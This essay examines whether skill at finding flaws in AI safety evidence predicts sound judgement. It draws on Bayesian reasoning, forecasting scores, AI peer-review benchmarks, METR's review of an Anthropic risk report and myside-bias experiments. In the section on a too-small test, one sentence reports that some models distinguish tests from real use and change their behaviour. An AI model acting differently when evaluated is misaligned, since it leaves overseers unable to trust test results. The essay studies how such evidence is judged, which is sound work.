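# Does skill at critiquing evidence predict sound object-level judgement in AI safety?

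## What is the difference between finding flaws and judging well?

People who are good at checking the papers, test results and arguments that make up much of the evidence in AI safety tend to gain a reputation for good judgement, but these are two different abilities. Critique skill is the ability to find real flaws in a study or argument without raising false ones. Object-level judgement is judgement about whether a claim is true, or about what will happen, as distinct from whether the evidence offered for it is good. Someone could have strong critique skill and poor object-level judgement. How often that happens matters to anyone who relies on critics' advice when releasing AI systems.

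In *"Other people are wrong" vs "I am right"*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2019) looked back at topics on which he had rejected conventional wisdom, including animal farming, economic policy and AI. He still thought the conventional views were wrong, but his own had not held up well either. In the early 2010s he thought the arguments against worrying about AI were pretty stupid, and he did not retract that. But he had pictured a single AI that would improve itself until it ran everything, and that therefore needed an off switch and good values. By 2019 he thought this picture was massively oversimplified. It ignored slower progress and powerful technologies that do not improve themselves, and it missed how hard it is to build a system that pursues even a simple goal. "My arguments against others were much higher quality than my actual beliefs," he wrote. He found it more worrying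 that he was much better at spotting holes in other people's arguments than in his own.

One complaint is that finding flaws is easier than judging well, because a single bad step can defeat an argument, while a correct account of how AI will develop has to get many steps right. Shlegeris, by then chief technology officer of the alignment research organisation Redwood Research, expanded on this in Clearer Thinking's *Taking pleasure in being wrong (with Buck Shlegeris)* (2022). He said that a clever teenager who wins every argument at school can end up with silly opinions, because winning only requires arguing better than the other side. The host, Spencer Greenberg, compared this to choosing the better of two chess moves when both lose the game. The other complaint is that people may be skilled at finding flaws but fail to look for them in their own beliefs.

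All of this evidence is one man's memory of cases he picked himself, judged by his own later opinion. Events have not settled most of the questions on his list. A commenter on the 2019 post also fairly objected that someone whose arguments are usually better than other people's is probably less wrong than they are, even if still wrong. If so, skill at critique would come with at least some accuracy.

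In *The hard part isn't noticing when papers are bad*, Lawrence Chan (2026) describes the same gap from his experience of reading research. Chan has worked at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and at the Good Judgment Project, which studied forecasting. He thinks his criticisms of new papers are generally correct, but when he looks further, he often concludes that a paper's core claims are right despite serious methodological problems. He argues that every paper contains questionable choices if examined closely enough, so the interesting question is whether they are serious enough to undermine the core claims. He thinks many readers, including people in AI safety, stop after one or two issues because finding a "gotcha" takes much less effort than finding out whether it matters. He asks critics to mark which of their objections are fatal.

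A fatal flaw is one serious enough that the evidence no longer supports the main claim. Deciding whether a flaw is fatal is harder than noticing it, but it is still a decision about the evidence. The claim may be true even if the flaw is fatal, since people often give bad arguments for true claims.

### A test with too few prompts

Suppose a developer gives a new model 50 prompts designed to make it delete a user's files without permission. The model deletes nothing, and the developer concludes that it is safe to release. A reviewer correctly objects that 50 prompts are too few, because a model that deletes files on one such prompt in a hundred would still pass all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

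Now the overseer, the person or body that must decide whether to accept a piece of work or deploy a system, asks the reviewer how likely the model is to delete files in use. The reviewer cannot answer from the 61% alone. They must also consider how the developer's earlier models behaved, what permissions this one will have, and how often users will put it in situations that might lead it to delete such files. They also cannot assume that the model behaves the same way outside tests. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international review of AI risks.

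In spring 2026, METR reviewed the AI company Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR rated the rigour of the analysis separately from its agreement with each claim. It listed the sample size as a minor issue. It was more concerned about the question of whether the model could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher, because the lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%. METR found the evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion, but still agreed with the conclusion because it was supported by METR's own evaluations and by months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

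METR's grading scheme also shows how easily the two abilities get mixed together. METR reserved the label "critical" for issues that would make it disagree with the key conclusion, and gave no issue that label. But it added that without outside evidence, it would likely have called some of the same issues critical. A flaw's grade therefore depended partly on what METR already believed about the model. This is a sensible way to advise an overseer, but it would be a poor way to measure critique skill separately from judgement.

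### Measuring critique

Nobody has a full list of the flaws in a real paper, so researchers insert known mistakes, called planted errors, to test whether reviewers find them. Medical researchers tested human reviewers this way well before anyone tested language models. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, describes a trial in which reviewers for the *BMJ* found on average three or fewer of nine major errors.

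Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built one of the more careful versions for AI systems. They took 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and planted 357 errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. The errors ran from subtle (a flipped sign on a minor term) to blatant (percentages that sum to more than 100). They also gave each reviewing system clean copies of the same papers, and a panel of language models, helped by code and algebra software, ruled on the objections that came back. This yields two numbers:

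- detection rate = planted errors found ÷ planted errors
- false-alarm rate = objections ruled clearly false ÷ all objections raised on clean copies

A false alarm is an objection to work that is sound on that point. The number of errors a reviewer catches means little without the number of false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to every sentence will catch every planted error. Yet of the eleven earlier systems and benchmarks that Zubeldia and colleagues compared with their own, only one fully measured false alarms. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted only the catches. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. The best system caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, while the worst caught 30 and made 125. Litvak says nobody knows how many of the comments were correct.

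The false-alarm rate also needs careful interpretation, because it can rise while the number of false objections falls. In the machine-learning half of the Zubeldia benchmark, a longer set of instructions cut the false objections from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 12 to 9 and its total objections from 131 to 69, so its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13%. An overseer who has to check every objection would prefer the longer instructions because they produce fewer objections, but one who wants to know how much to trust any single objection would prefer the shorter ones.

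Counting the flaws a reviewer finds doesn't measure whether those flaws matter. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%) and considered 86 of those (33%) substantive. In *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues planted only errors that invalidate a paper's key claims. The best model identified 39.1% of these, with ten guesses allowed for each.

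A bigger gap for AI safety is that the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues doesn't cover complaints about whether an experiment is adequate, such as "You used too few prompts". They left these out, along with missing controls and interpretive judgement, because such matters generally have no clear right answer to score against. Litvak includes errors of causal inference and generalisability, which are closer to complaints about adequacy, but doesn't count false alarms. A high score on the best available tests is therefore weak evidence that a critic can make the sort of objection safety reviewers most often need.

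### Measuring judgement

Judgement needs questions with answers. "Is the model safe?" will not do. "Will monitoring record an unauthorised deletion in the first three months of use?" will, because in three months somebody can look. The reviewer states a probability, and the standard way to mark it is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

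Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, completely confident but wrong forecasts score 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe, rather than a bolder or more cautious one.

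Suppose three models each passed the same 50-prompt test. Reviewers P and Q both correctly object that the test was too small, and then both make forecasts.

| Model | Deletion in use? | P's forecast | P's squared gap | Q's forecast | Q's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | Yes (1) | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| C | No (0) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
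| Brier score | | | 0.10 | | 0.54 |

As critics of the test, P and Q are level. As judges, P is good and Q does much worse than a coin. Q has treated a weak case for safety as a strong case for danger. (Three forecasts are of course far too few to rank two real people, who would need dozens at least.)

A Brier score combines two skills, and a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the rates at which things happen, so about a fifth of the events a forecaster puts at 20% should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Imagine 100 models of which 20 will misbehave. A forecaster who says 20% for every model has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and scores 0.16. Another says 60% for each of the 20 bad models and 50% for each of the 80 good ones. This forecaster sorts the models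 perfectly but gets a worse score, 0.232, because the probabilities are far from the true rates. An overseer choosing which models to hold back would much prefer the second forecaster. Reporting only Brier scores can therefore hide the skill that a particular decision needs.

The score has two further limits. It is only a fair comparison between people who answered the same questions, since some questions are much easier than others. It also barely separates forecasters on rare events. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 1% and one who gave it 0.1% get penalties of 0.0001 and 0.000001, and it would take a very large number of forecasts to tell them apart. Catastrophes are the main worry in AI safety, so researchers have to test judgement on more common events and hope that the skill carries over.

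### Why AI safety leans on critics

Overseers of AI use three kinds of critic. Sceptical reviewers look for weak points in a developer's case for safety, as METR did with Anthropic's. Red-teamers, which can be people or systems, search for ways an AI model can fail or be misused, and usually produce examples of failure. Critic models are language models used or trained to point out faults in the work of people or other systems.

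One reason to rely on critics is that they can show a flaw before a system is released, whereas an overseer cannot release a dangerous system to find out whose forecast was best. Another is that AI now helps produce more work than people have the attention to review, which pushes reviewers towards AI help, as Litvak argues of science in general. Criticism is also fairly easy to check. If a criticism concerns the number of prompts used, for example, an overseer can count them without trusting the reviewer's opinion of the model.

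In the file-deletion case, a red-teamer might find a 51st prompt on which the model wipes a folder. A critic model might find a deletion command in the original test's logs that failed because the model lacked permission. Both findings would be real and more informative than a remark about sample size, but the overseer would still need someone to estimate how often the model will wrongly delete users' files.

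### What a positive answer would look like

If critique skill predicts judgement, people or models who score higher on finding flaws, with false alarms counted against them, should also forecast more accurately on questions whose answers later become known. The two tests should use different material. Otherwise someone who knows the topic will do well on both, and the result will show only that knowledge helps.

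A correlation between finding flaws and judging well would be enough for choosing advisers, even if general intelligence or hard work explained both. But a laboratory that trains a model to find more flaws, and expects better verdicts to follow, needs improvement in the first skill to cause improvement in the second. A correlation among untrained people cannot establish that.

There is little direct evidence on AI safety researchers. Shlegeris and Chan did not score anyone, including themselves. Most measurements come from peer review, psychology and forecasting, where questions resolve sooner and critics usually know more about what a normal result looks like.

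## Why can a correct criticism leave the conclusion standing?

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed with its conclusion. The two judgements are consistent because a criticism changes how much one piece of evidence should count, and a conclusion can rest on other evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the change should be.

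Let H be a claim and E the result of a study, and write P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. By Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The probability that the claim is false follows the same pattern:

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(H | E) ÷ P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)] × [P(H) ÷ P(not H)]

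The odds that a claim is true, given a study's evidence, equal the odds before the study multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a developer claims that a new training method makes its model lie less, and an overseer gives this a 30% chance of being true before seeing any results. The odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. A study then finds less lying. If such a study would find less lying 60% of the time when the method works and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds rise to about 2.57, which is a probability of 72%.

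A reviewer then finds that some of the test questions were in the training data, so the model could have memorised honest answers. Suppose this means a useless method would produce the same result 40% of the time instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability falls to 39%.

| Likelihood ratio of the study | Probability of the claim (30% before) |
|---|---|
| 6 (no flaw) | 72% |
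| 1.5 (leaked questions) | 39% |
| 1 (fatal flaw) | 30% |
| 0.5 (result points the other way) | 18% |

The reviewer is right, and the overseer should become much less confident. But the claim is still more likely than it was before the study. Even a fatal flaw would only return the overseer's confidence to 30%. The study counts against the claim only if the likelihood ratio is below 1, meaning the result was more likely if the method doesn't work than if it does.

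Some very common criticisms can be correct and still weaken the evidence only modestly. Chikina and Pegden's *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) considers a small study with a 20% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. A positive result is four times as likely if the effect is real, so it raises the probability of a claim from 20% to 50%. A critic might object that five teams probably ran such a study and that journals publish only positive results. If the critic is right, seeing at least one positive result still raises the probability from 20% to 43%.

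A flaw can also cast doubt on parts of the work it doesn't directly affect. Chan points out in *The hard part isn't noticing when papers are bad* that an obvious problem the authors never addressed is a sign that they may not have been careful elsewhere. A reader who finds leaked test questions might reasonably trust the rest of the developer's analysis less.

Whether a drop from 72% to 39% matters depends on the decision. It would change the decision of an overseer who adopts any method that is more likely than not to work, but not of one who will try any method that takes few resources and has a 20% chance of working. *How Should We Critique Research?*, an essay on Gwern.net, measures a criticism's importance by the probability that it would change a decision based on the research. The essay lists more than forty possible flaws in a study and says nobody knows how much each matters in general.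 For example, treating answers on a five-point agreement scale as ordinary numbers is technically wrong, but the essay's author almost never saw a conclusion change when this was corrected. Mistaking correlation for causation is usually far more serious, because most correlations are not causal.

### When a bad argument counts against a claim

Logicians use the term "argument from fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because someone has argued for it badly. If a developer says that its model is safe because customers like it, the argument is close to worthless, but the model may still be safe. A reader who rejects a worthless argument should go back to what they believed before hearing it.

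People make the same mistake with data. *How Should We Critique Research?* describes studies of whether people infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* have more accidents. Some small studies produced almost the same estimate as larger ones but had too few participants to rule out chance. The researchers concluded that they had evidence against a link. They should have concluded the opposite, because adding their results to everyone else's would strengthen the case for a link.

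A bad argument does count against a claim when it is the best its advocates have and they would probably have a better one if the claim were true. Suppose a developer with a safe model would have strong evidence to show 80% of the time, and a developer with an unsafe model only 10% of the time. Then a weak safety case, offered as the best available, has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. An overseer who was 50% confident that the model was safe should drop to 18%.

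People do seem to reason this way. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed 95 students a fictional application to study mathematics at university. Some then read that the applicant was punctual and made an effort with his appearance. When this came from his maths teacher, it lowered the students' ratings of him, because a teacher would know whether he was good at maths and would want to say so if he was. The same words from a tutor who saw him once a term had no reliable effect. When the teacher had already praised his mathematics, the same remark raised his ratings slightly.

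Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, used a game to test how people respond to weak evidence. Two contestants see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant wants the judge to believe that the average length is above five inches, the other that it is below, and each may reveal one stick. If the first contestant shows a six-inch stick, the judge should suspect that the other four are no longer than that. Of the 723 participants, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest stick, and weak evidence moved their average belief away from the side it supported, to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 238 did not expect this, and their average stayed at 50.

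The effect can occur even when no advocate picks the evidence. Chikina and Pegden imagine a village whose museum displays photographs of animals rumoured to live in the forest. Bigfoot has many blurry photographs and no clear ones. The blurry photographs show that many people have gone looking, and somebody should have got a clear picture by now if Bigfoot were there. An animal with no photographs may be more likely to exist than Bigfoot, because perhaps nobody has looked for it.

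Chikina and Pegden model this by assuming that some claims attract more research than others and that readers see only the successes. Weak studies succeed 20% of the time on true claims and 5% on false ones, while strong studies succeed 90% of the time on true claims and 1% on false ones. In their formula, each additional weak success makes a claim *less* likely to be true if interest varies enough from claim to claim. If interest is the number of strong studies a claim can expect to attract, its variance across claims must be more than about 3.5 times its mean. The effect vanishes if researchers publish every result, and Chikina and Pegden warn against dismissing evidence just because someone can imagine better evidence.

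This matters for the developer in the previous section who tested a model with only 50 prompts. If the developer could easily have run 5,000, an overseer might wonder whether they did and disliked the results. If each prompt took an expert a week to write, the small number would be much less suspicious. The criticism that 50 is too few is equally correct in both cases, but it should make the overseer doubt the developer's conclusion more in the first. The overseer could also ask for the results of every test the developer ran.

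### Two critics

A critic's objection is evidence, so an overseer can treat the critic like a medical test. Suppose critics A and B both review the same 100 false claims and 100 true ones. A objects to 90 of the false claims and 80 of the true ones, while B objects to 60 and 15.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims objected to | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| True claims objected to | 80 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
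| Likelihood ratio for "this claim is false" | 1.125 | 4 |
| Chance the claim is false after an objection | 53% | 80% |
| Chance the claim is false after no objection | 33% | 32% |

Critic A catches 50% more false claims than critic B, but an objection from A barely changes the odds that a claim is false, because A objects to nearly everything. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* explains that the strength of a positive medical test depends only on the ratio between the rates at which it flags sick and healthy people. A positive result from a test that flags 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones is as strong as one from a test that flags 60% and 20%.

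A's silence is about as informative as B's, but much rarer. A stays silent on 30 of the 200 claims and B on 125. Someone who reads only the objections will think A is the more thorough reviewer, and in a sense this is true. A could even be the better choice for an overseer who can investigate all 170 of A's objections and badly wants to avoid missing a false claim.

Every objection A makes to a true claim could identify a real flaw in the study, since almost every study has some. So A might get a perfect mark on a test of critique skill that counts only real flaws found and false alarms raised, while giving overseers almost no help in telling true claims from false ones. To be more useful, A would have to learn which flaws are more common, or more serious, in studies whose claims turn out to be false.

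### Uneven scrutiny

A critic can also go wrong by choosing which studies to criticise. Suppose six independent studies address a claim that starts at even odds. Four support it, each with an apparent likelihood ratio of 3, and two oppose it just as strongly. Taken at face value, the studies raise the claim's probability to 90%. Now suppose all six share a flaw that cuts the strength of each from 3 to 1.5. A critic who discounts all six ends up at 69%. A critic who discounts only the four supporting studies ends up at 36% and concludes that the claim is probably false, even though all four criticisms are correct.

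In the Slate Star Codex post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), Scott Alexander describes an imaginary "Science Czar" who judges research on the minimum wage. When economists find that the minimum wage helps the economy, the Czar asks for a stricter test of statistical significance. They pass it, and he asks for a randomised trial. They run one across whole countries, and he worries about unpublished failures. Alexander sympathises with each of these objections. Then a team finds a nonsignificant trend towards harm at six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar declares the matter settled.

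The Czar is a caricature, but Alexander says he often sees the same thing in medicine. Someone excited by a single study in which a supplement cures cancer will list everything that could have gone wrong in the twenty studies that found no effect, even though the same things could have gone wrong in the study they like.

A much smaller difference in strictness can be enough. The Conversation's *Philosophy versus science versus politics* describes philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument about two rival scientific theories with committed supporters. The better theory eventually wins if the field is strict enough, but both can survive indefinitely if researchers are slightly more careless with their samples or slightly quicker to dismiss opposing arguments. Williamson's example is also imaginary, but it suggests that people can be skilled and mostly fair and still never agree.

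Uneven scrutiny is hard to spot in a single review, because each review may be excellent. It shows up only when someone compares the standards the critic applied to evidence on each side. Whether people with better reasoning skills are less prone to it is a question for psychology.

### What judgement needs besides critique

A critic who treats every study fairly still needs a starting probability that a claim is true. When half of all claims were false, a claim that Critic B objected to was 80% likely to be false. In a field where only one claim in ten is false, the same objection means the claim is 31% likely to be false, so it is still probably true. B is equally skilled in both cases, but may not know which kind of field this is.

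To judge the conclusion, a critic also needs evidence from outside the paper. A reviewer's task is usually to find the problems in one paper. The reviewer in the training example could find them all without learning that three other laboratories had tried the method, or whether it had worked for them.

Finally, the critic needs a rival explanation and some idea of how well it fits the evidence. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, and nobody can estimate that without considering what else might have produced the evidence. *Bayes' rule, odds form* gives the example of a murder in which Miss Scarlet starts out twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the killer, and the weapon is found to be a lead pipe. Plum would use a pipe 60% of the time and Scarlet only 6% of the time, so Plum is now five times as likely as Scarlet to have done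 it. A critic who pointed out that Plum often uses other weapons would be right, but Plum would still be the more likely killer because Scarlet would use a pipe so much less often.

In the same way, "the test questions leaked" is a complete criticism, but the overseer still has to judge how much the leak matters. That depends on how much a useless method would gain from it. If the gain is very small, the likelihood ratio stays near 6.

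### Critics who have produced nothing better

Some people think critics should do work of their own before others listen to them. This became an open dispute on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, over people who criticise posts but rarely write any. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, had compared one such critic to a coach who never plays the sport but complains at length whenever anyone else does.

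Zack M. Davis replied in *Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant* (2025) that a critical comment is valuable if it alerts readers to an error, which depends only on the comment's text. A commenter had recently corrected a mathematical mistake in one of Davis's posts. The correction would have been just as good if it had come from someone without a degree, a language model, or a program that produced it by chance while typing random characters. Once readers know how valuable a comment is, learning who wrote it doesn't change that value.

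Davis then qualified this by saying that readers often can't tell what a comment is worth, and in those cases the commenter's record is useful evidence. Nobody would let the random typist comment on their blog. But he thought a lack of posts was poor evidence about a commenter, because posts and comments are both just writing. A site might still want to discourage pure critics if they drive authors away, but its goal would then be something other than correctness.

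Habryka replied that readers are usually in the uncertain position. Outside technical subjects, he said, a criticism normally opens a long exchange, and its value depends on whether the critic is reasonable and intelligent. He argued that criticism is easy to produce, often wrong and hard to check. He considered good original work much better evidence that somebody is worth engaging with, because it is harder to produce and, where people can measure performance, easier to check. He made an exception for fields such as computer security, where a critic can demonstrate the flaw.

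Other commenters took positions in between. One said that a correct comment is more useful from a known expert, because readers can rely on it without redoing the mathematics. Another compared critics to editors, many of whom failed as authors but are very good at improving other people's books. A third asked why anyone would judge critics by their posts instead of their past criticisms.

That last suggestion seems best when the question is whether to believe an objection. The two imaginary critics differ in how often they object to false and true claims, and an overseer can learn those rates from their past objections. A critic can show that several different curves fit a forecaster's data equally well without ever having published a forecast. But Habryka has a point if the critic goes on to say what will happen instead. That takes a starting probability and a rival explanation, and someone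 who has only criticised has given no evidence of being good at choosing either. The most useful record would then be one of past predictions, not of writing posts. Nobody in the dispute had data on whether commenters who write posts are right more often than those who don't.

### Why a real link can look weak

This explains how a person can be good at critiquing evidence but poor at object-level judgement, or the reverse. The two skills could still correlate strongly across people, and a study could easily miss that correlation.

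Any test score is partly luck. A reviewer who finds five of nine planted errors in one paper may find three in the next. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. Luck in either test spreads the scores out without making them rise and fall together, so it weakens the correlation between them. Psychologists call this attenuation:

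observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

Suppose the true correlation between critique skill and judgement is 0.6, which would be strong for two mental abilities. If the critique test has a reliability of 0.5 and the forecasting test 0.6, researchers will see a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.33. They would need about 70 people for an 80% chance of detecting this, compared with about 20 for a correlation of 0.6.

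The right figure depends on who is asking. *How Should We Critique Research?* compares a psychologist with a university admissions office, both looking at how well test scores predict grades. The psychologist wants to know how the underlying abilities relate, and should correct for luck. The admissions office has to choose between applicants using their actual scores. Similarly, someone asking whether good critics tend to have good judgement should use the corrected correlation of 0.6. An overseer who hires reviewers on their critique scores can't remove the luck from those scores, but wants to predict good judgement itself rather than forecasting scores. Only the critique test's reliability therefore lowers the correlation, to 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. A more reliable critique test would raise it.

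Studying only experts can further weaken the correlation between critique skill and judgement, an effect called restriction of range. Height helps people become professional basketball players, but it predicts much less about who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, if AI safety organisations hire mainly people who are good at finding flaws, their staff will vary less in critique skill than people in general, so critique skill will explain less of who judges well. If the spread of true critique skill among staff is half that in the general population, a true correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.35 among staff.

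The two problems also compound, because the staff differ less in real skill while luck affects their scores as much as before, which makes the tests less reliable. With the same tests as above, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.11 among the staff, and would need about 600 of them for an 80% chance of detecting it. The correlation could even turn negative if an organisation hires people who are excellent at either criticism or forecasting, since many of its best critics would then be ordinary forecasters hired for their criticism, and vice versa.

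A weak correlation among experts is therefore poor evidence that the two abilities are unrelated, but it isn't evidence that they are strongly related either. A researcher who assumes the tests were unreliable, without measuring it, can "correct" almost any small correlation into a large one. Researchers can avoid this by testing the same people twice to measure reliability and by including some people who are bad at finding flaws.

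## Does reasoning skill make people fairer to claims they dislike?

A critic who is stricter with one side's evidence can reach the wrong conclusion even if every criticism is correct. Experiments suggest that people who reason well are more accurate in general but mostly no more even-handed than others.

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, ran the classic experiment. They picked 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each study's method. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a better method could not explain a preference for one result. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the students' average ratings of how well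 each study was done, on a scale from −8 to 8:

| Study's finding | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Death penalty doesn't deter murder | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Psychologists call this biased assimilation. The criticisms seem to have contributed to it. When supporters had seen only the unwelcome study's result, they said it moved them 0.7 points against the death penalty. After reading the details and criticisms, they said the study moved them 0.7 points in favour. After both studies, each side said its views had become more extreme.

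When Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with 118 people online, they found almost the same bias in the ratings. But supporters no longer moved against the death penalty after seeing only the unwelcome result, so that part of the original finding may have been chance. Guess and Coppock also doubt that the evidence made anyone more extreme. The original study had no comparison group and relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. How harshly a reviewer criticizes a study may therefore be a poor guide to how much it changed the reviewer's mind.

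### Intelligence and myside bias

Biased assimilation is one form of myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence, produce arguments and test hypotheses in ways that favour one's existing opinions. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews the research and concludes that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

The studies in their review that come closest to testing critique skill are by the psychologist Paul Klaczynski and colleagues, who asked people to critique flawed experiments. Participants agreed with the conclusions of some experiments but not others. People with greater verbal ability wrote better critiques of both kinds, but they were just as prone as everyone else to criticise experiments more harshly when they disliked the conclusions.

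Stanovich and West found something similar with cars. They told one group that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. They told another group the truth, that the figures were for the Ford Explorer, and asked whether Germany should ban it. Only 51% said yes. Participants above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as those below it.

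Intelligence does help when people know that they should set their opinions aside. For example, if all things that are smoked are good for the health, and cigarettes are smoked, it follows that cigarettes are good for the health, although this conclusion is false. More intelligent people are better at judging such arguments when researchers explicitly tell them to assume the premises and judge only the logic. Stanovich and colleagues think that intelligent people are better at putting their beliefs aside but often don't notice when a task calls for it.

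Most of these participants were university students, who may have had a narrow range of ability, which would weaken any correlation. But several of the correlations were zero, so correcting for a narrow range would barely change them.

Wanting to be right doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), researchers paid people bonuses for correctly judging whether conclusions followed logically. Political ideology and environmentalism affected their answers just as they did without the bonuses.

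### Gun bans and skin cream

Some psychologists went further and argued that skill makes the bias worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested 1,111 American adults on numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They then showed each person a table of results from an invented study. For some people the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun problem:

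| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

The table favours gun control, because crime went up in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without. Gun control looks bad at first glance because by far the largest number, 223, is the count of cities with gun control where crime went up. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half of the participants, which reversed the correct answer.

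With the skin cream, numerate people did much better than others, and politics made no real difference. With the gun ban, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was larger among the numerate. Kahan and colleagues estimated the gap at 45 percentage points for people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly and 25 points for those who had answered three correctly. When the correct answer suited their politics, numeracy improved performance by 21 points for conservative Republicans and 32 for liberal Democrats, but when it didn't, the improvements were only 3 and 11 points, too little to rule out chance.

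Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy. In their explanation, a numerate opponent of gun control sees the 223, likes the conclusion it suggests and accepts it without calculating further. A numerate supporter dislikes that conclusion and works out the percentages. They consider this behaviour rational in a way, because one person's opinion about gun laws changes no policy, but disagreeing with friends can hurt that person socially.

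The extra 20 points of bias among the numerate had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been quite small. Later studies mostly failed to find the extra bias. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. The original researchers had suggested that the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had confirmed would answer this objection.

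Participants read data tables about gun control and four other political topics. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half showed a bias of 19 points and the more numerate half a bias of 2, though this difference could be due to chance.

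So the evidence still supports the bias, but not the claim that numeracy makes it worse. Numerate people read unwelcome tables better than other people do, though they read welcome ones even better. The bias also doesn't appear on every topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes an experiment in which 1,114 people read similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, with no sign that politics affected their answers.

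The difficulty of the task also matters. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge from tables of four numbers whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for Islamic extremism. People then tried again with help. Explaining the calculation reduced their ideological bias only slightly, but adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People seem to rely on their opinions when the evidence is hard to read, and much of the evidence about AI systems is harder to read than these tables.

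### Other people's arguments

Shlegeris worried that he was much better at spotting holes in other people's arguments than in his own. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the same asymmetry in an experiment. Participants solved five short logic problems and explained their answers. They then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their own answer. On one problem, the researchers presented participants' own answer and explanation as someone else's, and told them they had originally given a different answer.

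About half of the participants later said they had noticed. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second. They were also more likely to reject it if it was wrong:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected own argument for a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected own argument for a correct answer | 41% | 43% |

The second experiment also tested how well people check their own answers. Participants gave a quick answer to the same problem, then had to justify it and could change it. Having to give reasons did almost nothing to help them find their mistakes, since they changed 17% of wrong answers and 13% of correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

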